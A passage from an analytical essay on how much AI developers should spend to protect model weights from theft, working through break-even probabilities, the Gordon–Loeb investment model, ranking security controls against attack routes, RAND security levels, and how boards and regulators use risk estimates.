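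A board can miss this if someone presents the two upgrades as a single package. Together they cost $5.1 billion a year and remove 80% of the risk, so the package breaks even at a starting probability of about 0.64%. At 1%, the package looks like a good deal because it prevents $8 billion of expected loss, but $6 billion of that benefit comes from the basic upgrade, which costs only $0.1 billion. The board would be paying the other $5 billion to prevent $2 billion of expected loss.

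It is also possible to calculate what the missing number is worth. Suppose the starting probability is equally likely to be 5% or 0.5%. The state-proof upgrade then has an average net benefit of $0.5 billion a year, so a developer that knows nothing more should buy it. If the developer could learn which figure was right, it would avoid a $4 billion annual mistake half the time, so the answer would be worth $2 billion a year. For the basic upgrade, the same knowledge would be worth nothing. (How a budget should change between these two extremes is a separate question.)

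The cost of delay matters as much as the probability of theft, so a board deciding whether to buy SL5 should also ask how much it would slow work down. If Karnofsky is right that state-proof security means something close to a pause, the annual cost might be $30 billion instead of $5 billion, and the starting probability would have to be above 15% to justify it. If Nevo is right that early preparation avoids most of the delay, the cost might be $2 billion, and 1% would be enough.

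### When delay is dangerous too

Someone who wants to defend maximal protection can always point to a larger loss. If a theft would cost $10 trillion on average, the state-proof upgrade breaks even at a starting probability of 0.25%. That is below the plausible range, so the upgrade again seems justified at any plausible probability.

But if security slows a careful developer down, a less careful one might take the lead and cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat one developer's pause as an opportunity. For this reason, he opposes one developer slowing down alone, though he might support a slowdown if the rest of the industry joined in.

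To include this possibility, let *a* be the amount by which protection lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe caused by theft, and *b* the amount by which delay raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe caused by a careless rival. If either catastrophe would cost the same amount, *K*, then:

net benefit = (*a* − *b*) × *K* − cost of protection

When *K* is very large, the cost of protection hardly matters. The choice then depends on whether *a* is larger than *b*, which we can't determine from *K*.

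The two could easily cancel out in the earlier example. Suppose one theft in ten leads to a $10 trillion catastrophe, which gives the same average loss of $1 trillion. The state-proof upgrade lowers the breach probability from 2% to 1%, so *a* is 0.1 percentage points. Suppose the delay also makes it 5 percentage points more likely that a careless rival leads in a given year, and that such a leader raises the chance of catastrophe that year by 2 percentage points. Then *b* is 5% of 2 percentage points, which is also 0.1, and the developer would spend $5 billion a year without reducing the overall chance of catastrophe.

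| Increase in the chance that a careless rival leads | *b* | Net benefit if *K* is $10 trillion | Net benefit if *K* is $1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 0.04 points | $1 billion | $595 billion |
| 5 percentage points | 0.10 points | −$5 billion | −$5 billion |
| 8 percentage points | 0.16 points | −$11 billion | −$605 billion |

Raising the stakes a hundredfold makes it more important to choose correctly, but doesn't make the correct choice easier to identify. This is a serious problem for the claim that huge losses make probabilities unimportant. If only one option risks a huge loss, a rough lower bound on the probability of that loss may be enough. But if both options risk comparable losses, the developer needs to know which of two small changes in probability is larger, and that may take more precision than anyone has.

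It is also fairly natural to assume here that the losses are similar, because the same event, a careless rival taking the lead, could cause both. The rival might take the lead because the careful developer slowed down or because the rival stole the developer's weights.

One reply is that the danger from delay is much more speculative than the danger from theft. Estimating *b* requires guessing how long the delay would last, whether a rival would overtake the developer, whether that rival would be less careful, and whether its carelessness would lead to disaster. Most of the attack routes on RAND's list, by contrast, have already worked against other targets. A developer that gives the two dangers equal weight may therefore be treating guesses as evidence.

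That reply is right about the theft but weaker about its consequences. Nobody has seen stolen weights cause a catastrophe either, so *a* also depends on a guess about what the thief would do. And at least one part of the case against delay is easy to observe, since several companies are plainly competing for the lead. The reply justifies more doubt about *b* than about *a*, but not setting *b* to zero.

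Another reply is that developers benefit from saying that delay is dangerous. A company that wants to avoid expensive security can describe its rivals as reckless, and each rival can say the same about it. Karnofsky, who works for Anthropic, describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the company's models lacked the capabilities that would have triggered the old policy's strictest requirements. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but the same pressure could easily affect its estimate of *b*.

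A company that argues a delay would help its rivals may be right, even though it has an interest in the answer. That interest is still a good reason for its board to ask someone outside the company to estimate how much a delay would help rivals, and to reject the argument if the company can't say roughly how long the delay would be. The estimate shouldn't come from people who sell security, because they have an interest in the opposite answer.

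The objection also applies only to protection that causes a substantial delay. The basic upgrade costs little and barely slows anyone down, so *b* is close to zero and competition doesn't justify skipping it. For the state-proof upgrade, *b* would be smaller if the developer prepared early or if its competitors had to meet the same standard. A rule that covered only American companies would leave Chinese companies free to catch up, although it might make it harder for them to steal from the American ones.

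## How much to spend as the probability changes

Most security budgets can be set at many levels, not just two. A developer can hire five more security engineers or fifty, and it can monitor a few of its systems closely or all of them. The breach probability therefore affects the size of the budget, and a wrong estimate makes the developer spend somewhat too much or too little.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

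*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) provides the standard model for setting such a budget. Gordon and Loeb multiply the chance of an attack by the chance that an attack succeeds under present security to get the breach probability, *p*. Spending an extra amount *z* on security lowers only the chance that an attack succeeds. They assume that each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before, and that no budget can bring it to zero.

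One of the simplest curves that fits these assumptions is:

breach probability after spending *z* = *p* / (1 + *az*)

Here *a* measures how effectively spending reduces the breach probability. If *a* is 1 per $100 million, spending $100 million halves the probability, spending $200 million cuts it to a third of its original value, and spending $900 million cuts it to a tenth.

The best budget minimises the sum of the spending and the expected loss that remains, which is how *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) states the problem:

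total cost = *z* + *pL* / (1 + *az*)

The solution takes three steps:

- When the developer has already spent *z*, one more dollar lowers the expected loss by *apL* / (1 + *az*)² dollars.
- The developer should keep spending until that saving falls to exactly one dollar, which happens when (1 + *az*)² = *apL*.
- Taking the square root and rearranging gives *z* = (√(*apL*) − 1) / *a*.

If *apL* is 1 or less, the first dollar saves at most a dollar and every later dollar saves less, so the best extra budget is zero.

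Suppose a theft would cost $100 billion, counting harm to everyone, as it would in the earlier trillion-dollar example if the thief's lead lasted a year. If *a* is 1 per $100 million, extra spending is worthwhile only when *p* is above 0.1%.

| Breach probability now | Expected loss with no extra spending | Best budget per year | Breach probability after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $0.3 billion | $73 million | 0.17% |
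| 3% | $3 billion | $448 million | 0.55% |
| 30% | $30 billion | $1.63 billion | 1.7% |

The breach probability varies a hundredfold in this table, but the best budget varies only about 22-fold. Because of the square root, a developer that learns its breach probability is four times what it thought should only slightly more than double its budget.

### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose the developer believes that *p* is 3% and spends $448 million a year. The next table compares its total cost with the lowest cost it could have achieved if it had known the true value of *p*.

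| True breach probability | Total cost | Lowest possible cost | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $502 million | $246 million | $256 million (104%) |
| 1.5% | $722 million | $675 million | $47 million (7.0%) |
| 6% | $1,543 million | $1,449 million | $94 million (6.5%) |
| 30% | $5,925 million | $3,364 million | $2,561 million (76%) |

Misjudging the breach probability by a factor of two adds about 7% to the total cost, and a factor of ten adds much more. An error in the decimals is trivial. If the true probability were 3.1%, budgeting for 3% would waste about $150,000 a year out of a total cost of $1 billion.

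On this curve, as long as some spending is worthwhile, underestimating *p* by a given factor costs that many times as much as overestimating it by the same factor. Underestimating *p* by a factor of ten therefore costs ten times as many dollars as overestimating it by a factor of ten, even though the overestimate looks worse in percentage terms.

A developer that considers 0.3%, 3% and 30% equally likely values of *p* should budget for their average, 11.1%, rather than the middle figure, because total cost rises in a straight line with *p*. That budget is $954 million a year. Learning which of the three figures was right would save the developer $472 million a year on average. Then learning whether a figure of "3%" was really 2% or 4%, again with equal odds, would save only another $16 million.

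When the only choice was whether to buy a single protective measure, a large enough loss made information about *p* worthless. When the budget can vary, that information still matters, because even if every plausible figure justifies spending something, each justifies a different amount. If the loss were $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, learning which of the three figures was right would be worth $4.7 billion a year, ten times as much as before.

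### Why moderate errors are cheap

At the best budget, the last dollar spent saves exactly one dollar. The next few dollars save nearly a dollar each, so spending them wastes very little. A graph of total cost against spending is therefore almost flat around its lowest point.

The same thing happens in many other decisions. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (von Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) examines experiments that pay people for correct answers. In one example, a person earns a cent for naming the brighter of two objects. The best strategy is to name the first object whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be brighter. But someone who used any cutoff between 25% and 75% would lose at most about 8% of the best possible average earnings, provided that all levels of confidence were equally common.

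As decision theorists, they were somewhat embarrassed to conclude that getting probabilities exactly right is unimportant. They also thought flat optima might help explain how the world keeps working when so many people make bad decisions. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) presents the effect as useful, because it lets people choose simpler and cheaper models without losing much. A developer could similarly settle for a rough estimate of *p* from a few weeks of work.

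Von Winterfeldt and Edwards note an exception to their conclusion when a decision is so large that even a small percentage loss is a lot of money. A 1% loss on a billion-dollar decision is $10 million. In the weights example, a twofold underestimate costs $94 million a year, which would easily pay for a serious study if the study could correct the error. Their result also assumes that the decision-maker has already discarded any option that is worse than another in all circumstances, so a flat optimum doesn't limit the losses of a developer that buys useless equipment.

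### Errors in the other inputs

The formula for the best budget contains the breach probability *p* and the loss *L* only as a product, so a tenfold error in either changes the budget by the same amount. A developer that knew *p* was 3%, but didn't know whether a theft would cost $100 billion or $1 trillion, wouldn't know whether to spend $448 million or $1.63 billion.

Errors in *a*, the effectiveness of spending, usually matter less than errors in *p*. If the developer budgets for *p* = 3% and spending turns out to be half as effective as it assumed, its total cost is only 1.8% above the lowest possible. If spending is twice as effective, the excess is 3.4%. Both are well below the roughly 7% excess from a twofold error in *p*. The developer is much worse off when security works badly, but changing the budget does little to help.

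*Robustness of Optimal Investment Decisions in Mixed Insurance/Investment Cyber Risk Management* (Mazzoccoli and Naldi, 2020) reached a similar result for companies that combine security spending with insurance. It found that to choose the right investment, companies need an accurate estimate of vulnerability (the chance that an attack succeeds), but their estimate of how effective the spending is can be less accurate. However, *Optimal investment in cyber-security under cyber insurance for a multi-branch firm* (Mazzoccoli and Naldi, 2021) concluded that uncertainty about vulnerability had no significant effect on the investment chosen.

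These findings seem to conflict. Part of the difference might arise because the later model describes a company whose branches can spread a breach to its headquarters, and part because the analyses allowed for different amounts of uncertainty. In the weights example, a reader could defend either conclusion by assuming a tenfold error or a small one. Both models also fit weight theft poorly because they include insurance, and no insurer is likely to cover a $100 billion loss.

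### When a higher probability justifies less spending

With the curve used so far, a higher *p* always justifies at least as large a budget. Gordon and Loeb show that this isn't true of every reasonable curve. In a second type they describe, very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. In one of their examples, a company stands to lose $400,000 and should spend nothing if the chance of a successful attack is below about 10% or above about 70%. By their formula, the best budget peaks at about $47,000 when the chance is near 50%.

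They give the example of a company trying to sell one of its businesses. So many people know about the sale that monitoring all of them would cost more than it was worth. A developer facing a leading state may be in a similar position, because the state can attack in so many ways.

The best budget therefore depends on why *p* is high. Suppose *p* is 30%, with 3 percentage points coming from criminals and insiders and 27 from a state. If spending works as before against the criminals and insiders but is only a thousandth as effective against the state, the best budget is about $540 million, a third of the $1.63 billion that the original curve gives for the same *p*.

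Resistance to spending doesn't always lower the best budget. If spending were a hundredth as effective against the state, instead of a thousandth, the best budget would be about $6.5 billion. The developer would have to spend a great deal to make any progress, but this would be worthwhile because the expected loss from the state alone is $27 billion a year. A developer that knows *p* to the nearest percentage point but not which of these cases it is in could be wrong about its budget by a factor of 12.

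### The 37% rule and fixed costs

The model's best-known result is that a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on extra security. The exact limit is 1/*e*, where *e* is about 2.718, and Gordon and Loeb prove it for both of their types of curve. For the curve *p* / (1 + *az*), the limit is 25%, and the best budget reaches it only when *apL* is 4.

The rule sets a ceiling on spending, and a board that treated it as a target could overspend by billions of dollars. At a breach probability of 30%, the expected loss in the weights example is $30 billion, so the ceiling of 37% is about $11 billion, nearly seven times the best budget. The rule also still requires an estimate of *p*, because the ceiling rises from $0.18 billion to $7.4 billion across the plausible range of 0.5% to 20%.

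It also has counterexamples. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their proof assumes a company can add security without first paying a fixed cost. Suppose a developer has to spend $1 billion a year on a secure building before any other spending has an effect, after which the original curve applies. It should spend nothing if *p* is below about 1.7%. Just above that point, it should spend $1.32 billion in total, which is 76% of its expected loss.

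Fixed costs also make moderate errors more expensive. Suppose the developer believes *p* is 1.5% when it is really 2%. On the smooth curve, this mistake costs it $9 million a year. If it needs the building, the same mistake costs it $206 million a year, because it spends nothing when it should spend $1.35 billion.

Gordon and Loeb defend smooth curves by pointing out that companies can often split a large commitment into small payments, and can later dismiss staff or sell equipment. This is true of hiring analysts or buying monitoring software, but much less true of the upper security levels, because a half-finished shielded data centre protects nothing. The flat optimum is therefore most reassuring in the middle of the security scale, and much less so at the step to state-proof protection. In the earlier two-upgrade example, that step was worth buying only above a starting probability of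 2.5%.

### Attackers, catastrophes and a curve nobody has measured

Gordon and Loeb also leave out attackers who respond to new defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs the cost of an attack against the gain. The best budget can then jump as vulnerability changes, and the original model's budget is too low over broad ranges of vulnerability. The best budget may even be as high as the full potential loss, far above 37% of the expected loss.

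Spending above the ceiling could make sense if an attack is almost certain to succeed otherwise and the attacker gives up once the defences are strong enough. Criminals who want money might give up, but a rich state probably won't, so the case for spending that much is weaker for the attackers who would be most expensive to defend against.

The original Gordon-Loeb model also covers only a single period. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends it to attacks that come in bursts. For model weights, *p* could rise quickly after a developer trains a much stronger model. A developer can hire more analysts within months, but buildings and chips take years, so the budget for those has to depend on a forecast of *p* rather than its present value.

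A more basic problem is that Gordon and Loeb say their model isn't meant for catastrophic losses or for protecting national assets. It assumes a risk-neutral decision-maker, which they consider unrealistic when a loss is immense. A $100 billion loss would be bad but bearable for the United States, at about 0.3% of GDP, so the example above is probably within the model's limits if a government is deciding. A $10 trillion loss is outside those limits. A risk-averse decision-maker should spend more than the formula recommends, but how much more depends on how risk-averse they are, which can't be learned from a better estimate of *p*.

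Nobody has measured how the breach probability falls with spending at an AI developer. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), part of the university where Gordon and Loeb worked, reported that researchers had tested the Gordon-Loeb model and "at least partially confirmed" it in several settings, but those tests long predate efforts to protect the weights of large language models. Measuring the relationship directly would require comparing theft rates at developers that spend different amounts, and there are no confirmed thefts to compare.

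The shape of the curve substantially changes the best budget. Suppose the breach probability falls faster, to *p* / (1 + *az*)², which belongs to the same family that Gordon and Loeb studied. The best budgets at 0.3%, 3% and 30% are then about $82 million, $291 million and $743 million. A hundredfold range in *p* now leads to only a ninefold range in spending, and the budget at 30% is less than half of what it was under the first curve.

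## Choosing among security controls

A developer with a fixed security budget should start with the controls that remove the most risk per dollar. That ranking depends on how likely each attack route is compared with the others, and usually not on the overall breach probability.

### Risk removed per dollar

Each attack route has its own yearly chance of leading to a theft. When these chances are small, they add up to roughly the breach probability, *p*, and each route accounts for a share of it. To find a control's overall risk reduction, *r*, multiply each route's share by the fraction of thefts the control prevents on that route, then add up the results:

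*r* = (share of route 1 × reduction on route 1) + (share of route 2 × reduction on route 2) + …

The control then saves *r* × *p* × *L* a year. Since *p* and *L* are the same for every control on the list, they cancel out when the developer compares two controls, and only *r* and the price matter.

Suppose the weights can be stolen only by an insider or through remote intrusion, and the developer can afford only one of two controls. Control X requires a second person to approve any access to the weights, which halves the chance of insider theft. Control Y costs the same and cuts the chance of theft through remote intrusion by 80%.

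| Insiders' share of the risk | Risk removed by X | Risk removed by Y | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 48% | Y |
| 60% | 30% | 32% | Y |
| 65% | 32.5% | 28% | X |
| 90% | 45% | 8% | X |

X is a better choice than Y when insiders account for more than about 61.5% of the risk, whether the breach probability is 0.5% or 5%. If a new AI model doubled the chance of theft by every route, the developer should still buy the same control. If it doubled only the chance of theft by remote intrusion, an insider share of 65% would fall to 48%, and the developer should buy Y instead of X.

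A small mistake about the shares makes little difference. A developer that buys X when insiders pose 60% of the risk gives up only two percentage points of risk reduction. But a developer that buys Y because it believes insiders pose 60% of the risk, when they really pose 90%, removes 8% of the risk instead of 45%.

Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, notes that many companies use software that scores risks with simple formulas such as probability times impact. Such a score can identify the largest danger, but the best purchase may be a control against a smaller one. For example, when insiders pose 60% of the risk, they are the largest danger, but control Y is the better buy even though it does nothing about them.

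The cancellation is only approximate when probabilities are large. If theft by an insider is 1.5 times as likely as theft by remote intrusion, Y is better below a breach probability of about 26%, and X is better above it. That threshold is above the plausible range of 0.5% to 20%, so most developers can ignore it.

The loss may also depend on who the thief is. If a remote intruder would do twice as much harm as an insider, the ranking changes as if the probability of remote intrusion had doubled. The developer should then use each route's share of the expected loss.

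Finally, the total breach probability matters if the developer is unsure of it and the mix of routes changes with it. Suppose there is an even chance that a leading state wants the weights. If none does, *p* is 1% and insiders account for 90% of it. If one does, *p* is 10% and insiders account for 40%. The developer should average the probability of each route, not the shares. On average, Y lowers the breach probability by 2.4 percentage points and X by only 1.2, because most of the expected thefts happen when a state is interested. Averaging the shares would give insiders 65%, which seems to favour X.

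### Where to stop buying

If the budget isn't fixed, the developer also has to decide how many of the listed controls to buy, and that does depend on the total risk. In the next example, a theft would cost $100 billion, counting harm to everyone, and insiders account for 60% of the risk. The developer buys the controls in the order shown.

| Control | Cost per year | Share of the original risk removed | Break-even breach probability |
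|---|---|---|---|
| Y | $50 million | 32% | 0.16% |
| X | $50 million | 30% | 0.17% |
| Closer monitoring of staff | $150 million | 5% | 3% |
| Isolated research network | $1 billion | 10% | 10% |

A developer with exactly $100 million should buy X and Y at any breach probability in the plausible range. A developer without a fixed budget should buy only X and Y if *p* is 1%, add the monitoring if *p* is 5%, and buy everything if *p* is 15%. The controls rank in the same order at all three probabilities.

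### Attackers who change routes

The ranking so far assumes that a thief who fails on one route gives up. When insiders pose 60% of the risk, Y is ahead of X by only two percentage points. X would be the better choice if more than one in 16 of the remote thieves that Y stops went on to succeed by bribing an employee. This assumes that the insiders X stops don't switch to hacking, which is reasonable for a disgruntled employee who has no hacking skills.

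Some attackers will look for the weakest route. In a passage quoted by SecurityInfoWatch, Cox and colleagues recommend that the defender predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choose the defence that leaves the attacker with the worst options.

Suppose a state attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding through an insider and an 8% chance through remote intrusion, and always chooses the route more likely to succeed.

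| Controls in place | Chance through an insider | Chance through remote intrusion | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| Y only | 10% | 1.6% | 10% |
| X only | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| X and Y | 5% | 1.6% | 5% |

On its own, Y doesn't lower the chance of theft by this state, because the state was going to use an insider anyway. Once X is in place, Y lowers that chance by three percentage points. Doubling or halving all the probabilities wouldn't change which control to buy first.

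Real attackers are somewhere in between. A state may not know which route is easiest, and it can try several at once. A criminal who happens to find a stolen password will probably use it without comparing alternatives. If anyone knew what share of past thefts used each route, those figures would therefore be a better guide to future thefts by criminals than to future thefts by states.

One way to deal with switching is to put a control where many routes meet. A bribed employee and a remote hacker both have to get terabytes of data out of the building, so a limit on outgoing bandwidth slows both. If a limit that cost as much as X or Y removed 30% of the risk on every route, it would remove 30% of the total risk whatever the shares were. If the insider share could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, X might remove as little as 15% and Y as little as 8%. A developer that knows very little about its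 attackers has good reason to prefer the bandwidth limit, although the limit does nothing about someone who walks out with the storage drives.

Detection can also work across attack routes. In a study of AI-enabled biological weapons, RAND (2026) argues that determined attackers with enough resources can work around barriers, so defenders also need systems that notice suspicious patterns. It also suggests that cutting off access may stop a lone individual, while a well-funded group is more likely to be deterred by higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught. The point about barriers applies equally to the theft of model weights. Deterrence is less certain to carry over, because a state may not much mind getting caught once it has a copy of the model.

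### Controls that overlap or need each other

If two controls each halve remote intrusion and work independently, together they remove 75% of it. The second removes only half as much as the first, so a developer should recalculate its ranking of the remaining controls after each purchase.

Cox (2009) points out in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that working down a priority list may not produce the best set of measures when their benefits are uncertain and correlated. Suppose a developer can afford two of three equally expensive controls against remote intrusion. Controls A and B each have an 80% chance of stopping an intrusion, but both rely on the same login system, so they always fail together. Control C has a 70% chance and fails independently. A priority list puts A and B at the top, but buying both gives only an 80% chance of stopping the intrusion, while buying A and C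 gives a 94% chance.

Attack routes also overlap, since real attackers typically combine several techniques, as RAND notes. A thief might trick an employee into revealing a password, then exploit a software flaw to gain wider access. Blocking either step could prevent the theft, so it counts towards both routes' shares, and the shares can add up to more than 100%.

Some controls are useful only in combination. If data can leave a building through two network connections, limiting one achieves little because a thief can use the other, but limiting both might stop most thefts. A developer that scored the two limits separately would score each near zero and adopt neither, so it should score them together.

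RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a much larger package: SL5 buildings for running finished models, with strict separation between parts of the system, links that physically carry data in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. RAND thinks developers could build these today with proven technology. This is consistent with the judgement that a whole company can't yet reach SL5, because the buildings would have limited connectivity and fixed software, and RAND recommends them mainly for uses such as national security and emergency response.

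The building also protects only the copy of the model inside it. If the developer trains the model at an ordinary site and keeps a copy there, a state can steal that copy. Most of the building's value then depends on what the developer does at the training site.

### What red-team tests reveal

A red-team test, in which hired attackers try to reach a target, can provide evidence about *r* that no estimate of *p* contains. An annual breach probability of 5% could mean that thieves try ten times a year with a 0.5% chance of success each time, or that they try once a decade with a 50% chance. Although *p* is the same in both cases, a developer whose defences fail half the time has far more to gain from improving them than one whose defences almost always hold.

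To estimate *r*, the developer could run the same test with and without the control. Suppose testers reach a dummy copy of the weights in 10 of 20 attempts without the control and in 2 of 20 with it. The best estimate of *r* is then 80%, but it is rough because there were so few attempts. The true success rate with the control could plausibly be between about 1% and 32%, so even if the rate without it is exactly 50%, *r* could be between about 37% and 98%.

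The developer can also learn what the testers do after a control stops them. If a quarter of them then get in another way, the developer can estimate how often attackers would switch routes. Testing X alone, Y alone and both together would show whether the two controls overlap or strengthen each other. Even a perfect estimate of the breach probability would not include either result.

RAND recommends that AI developers hire outside red teams to imitate the attackers they worry about. Developers don't appear to have published test results that would let outsiders calculate *r* for weight theft. The nearest public substitute is expert opinion. For its study of algorithmic insights, RAND asked experts to rate how feasible each attack was and how well defences would work, then compared the ratings to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. The ratings are useful for designing a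 standard, but the experts made them without carrying out any attacks.

Testers can't extort employees or spend several years and $1 billion on an operation, so a control that stops testers may not stop a leading state. To estimate the shares, a developer also needs the number of attempts on each route, which has to come from its own logs and from intelligence agencies.

### RAND's SL3 framework

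RAND's SL3 framework, published in August 2026, sets priorities without estimating a breach probability. RAND adapted the framework's 262 controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. A developer can add the controls in stages over six to 12 months.

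Choosing which routes to close by how feasible they are makes sense for a standard that many companies will use, because each company faces a different mix of attackers and there are no confirmed thefts from which to calculate each route's share. It also makes sense against attackers who look for the weakest route, since closing 30 feasible routes and leaving one open may do very little to stop them.

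Feasible attacks are not always likely, so feasibility alone is not enough to decide which controls to install first. Suppose two routes are equally feasible, but criminals try one every week and the other once a decade. The first will lead to roughly 500 times as many thefts. A developer that can install only 50 controls in the first two months should start with those that protect the first route.

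An older American government method could help put the controls in order. FedRAMP's *Threat Based Risk Profiling Methodology* scores each control in the same catalogue by how effective it is against known threats. FedRAMP, which sets security requirements for cloud services used by the government, developed the method with the cybersecurity agency CISA. The scores are for ordinary cloud systems, so a developer would have to adjust them for thieves who want one very large file.

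### Weights compared with everything else

A company that ranks controls by how well they prevent weight theft can neglect other kinds of security. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky worries that Anthropic neglected smaller improvements while it guarded its weights. He still considers the limits on outgoing bandwidth "a pretty good bet", but he no longer thinks protecting weights is obviously the best use of security effort, and he accepts some responsibility for having emphasised it.

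People at Anthropic also disagreed about which thieves they had to stop. Some thought the ASL-3 standard required stopping even skilled technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky thinks the company probably met that lower standard even without the bandwidth limits. If he is right, the main reason for the limits was to guard against insiders whom some colleagues thought the standard didn't cover.

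Karnofsky led the drafting of the policy that replaced Anthropic's old one, so he has some reason to find fault with the old priorities. He gives no figures for what the neglected improvements would have prevented. Still, a company can easily make the mistake he describes when it has a public target for one kind of theft and none for the others.

Protecting algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI models, draws on the same money. RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief able to apply stolen insights can use them in successive generations of models.

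RAND lists 44 attack routes for insights, 38 of which also apply to weights. The other six include questioning employees without their realising it, hiring or befriending former staff, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The 20 experts RAND consulted were most worried about spies who work through people. Bandwidth limits can't stop an employee from giving away an idea in conversation.

The total breach probability affects the ranking again when some controls protect weights and others protect insights. Suppose a developer expects to lose $3 billion a year from stolen insights and would lose $100 billion if its weights were stolen. Three controls cost the same. Bandwidth limits remove 30% of the risk to weights but none to insights. Stricter rules about which teams can share research remove 20% of the risk to insights but none to weights. Better login security and faster software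 updates remove 15% of both risks.

| Breach probability for weights | Saved by bandwidth limits | Saved by sharing rules | Saved by better basic security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $150 million | $600 million | $525 million |
| 2% | $600 million | $600 million | $750 million |
| 20% | $6,000 million | $600 million | $3,450 million |

The sharing rules are the best purchase if the breach probability is below 1%, basic security is best between 1% and 3%, and bandwidth limits are best above 3%. An informed person could defend a value in any of these ranges. The breach probability matters here because it changes the value of protecting weights but not the value of protecting insights. A developer that compares only controls for weights doesn't have this problem, but it may be comparing the wrong controls.

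RAND doesn't estimate the harm from stolen insights, so a developer would need its own loss estimate to use in place of the $3 billion. The choice is easiest at the lowest security levels, where RAND finds that the controls for weights and insights largely overlap. The controls diverge at higher levels, and RAND accepts that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

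## What boards and regulators do with probabilities

The calculations so far concern what a developer should decide, given its uncertainty about the breach probability. But a security chief who is sure that a protective measure is worth its cost still needs the board to approve the spending, and may not get that approval. A regulator may also want to hold the developer to a standard, and outsiders may want to check its reasoning. Any of them might ask for a number even when it would not change the ideal decision.

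### Winning a budget

A security chief who asks the board for $0.5 billion because the risk of theft is "high" gives it nothing to compare with the revenue forecast a manager can show when asking for the same sum for a new data centre.

The security chief can use the break-even formula to give the board a figure without estimating *p*. For a trillion-dollar loss, the $0.5 billion protection is worth its cost if it would prevent at least one theft every 2,000 years. If the board counts only the company's own loss of $10 billion, the protection would have to prevent at least one every 20 years, which a sceptical director could reasonably doubt.

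Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their protections without citing a probability of theft, because they could not rule out dangerous capabilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky credits much of the old policy's influence inside Anthropic to a public goal that the leadership supported, and says that anyone whose work endangered the goal met resistance. Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public on how it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky says that writing it helped the company find its weaknesses, and that staff later questioned changes to safeguards because they would have to explain them in the next update. This is one insider's account of a company that already took these risks seriously, so it is weak evidence about how to persuade a board that doesn't.

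Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue that numbers help decision-makers compare AI risks with each other and with better-studied risks in other industries. That is plausible, but their paper presents a method and does not test whether boards act differently when they see its results. A fair test would give similar boards the same evidence, in numbers for some and in words for others, and compare how much they decided to spend on security. Surveys of companies that say measuring their cyber risk led to action are much weaker evidence, because companies that pay for such measurements may already be more willing to spend on security. The evidence is weaker still if the firm that sells the measurements ran the survey.

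### Colours instead of numbers

Many companies show their boards a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact, coloured from green to red. A matrix can rank dangers in the wrong order, so Cox's criticism that simple scores can lead to poor purchases applies here too.

Suppose a matrix gives one point for a yearly chance below 1%, two for 1% to 10%, and three for anything higher. It gives one point for a loss below $1 billion, two for $1 billion to $100 billion, and three for anything higher. The company multiplies the two scores.

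| Danger | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected loss per year | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | 0.9% | $1 trillion | $9 billion | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Attack that shuts down the company's services | 12% | $2 billion | $0.24 billion | 3 × 2 = 6 |

The shutdown scores twice as high as the theft, although its expected loss is less than a thirtieth of the theft's. The main fault is that the top band for losses gives $101 billion and $1 trillion the same score.

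A matrix can avoid most of this problem if every band covers a factor of ten and the company adds the scores instead of multiplying them. A danger's expected loss is then never more than ten times that of a danger with a higher score, though the expected losses of two dangers with the same score can still differ by almost a factor of 100. Murray and colleagues describe a similar scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues, which uses bands that span orders of magnitude and defines the odds for each level of likelihood. A board that uses such a matrix still needs to know *p*, but only to the nearest order of magnitude.

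### A border rule with an unknown benefit

In 2007, the American government wanted people entering the country by land from Canada and Mexico to carry a passport or a similar document. Congress had ordered the change in a 2004 law on intelligence and terrorism, but the White House budget office still expected an analysis of costs and benefits. The costs were fairly easy to estimate, but nobody knew how many terrorist attacks the documents would prevent.

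LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a RAND working paper, calculated how much the rule would have to achieve:

required risk reduction = yearly cost of the rule / yearly expected loss from terrorism

This is also the break-even method, but with a different unknown. Stewart and Mueller assumed how well each aviation defence worked and solved for the number of attacks. LaTourrette and Willis solved for the effect of the rule, taking the expected loss from a model built for insurers. The model's makers ask experts twice a year about terrorists' intentions and abilities.

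The preferred version of the rule would cost $360 million a year. At the model's standard level of risk, expected losses from terrorism would be $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on the values assigned to a life and an injury. The rule would have to reduce those losses by 7% to 13% to cover its cost. Across all the assumptions, the required reduction ranged from 35%, if the expected loss was $1 billion, to 3.5%, if it was $10 billion.

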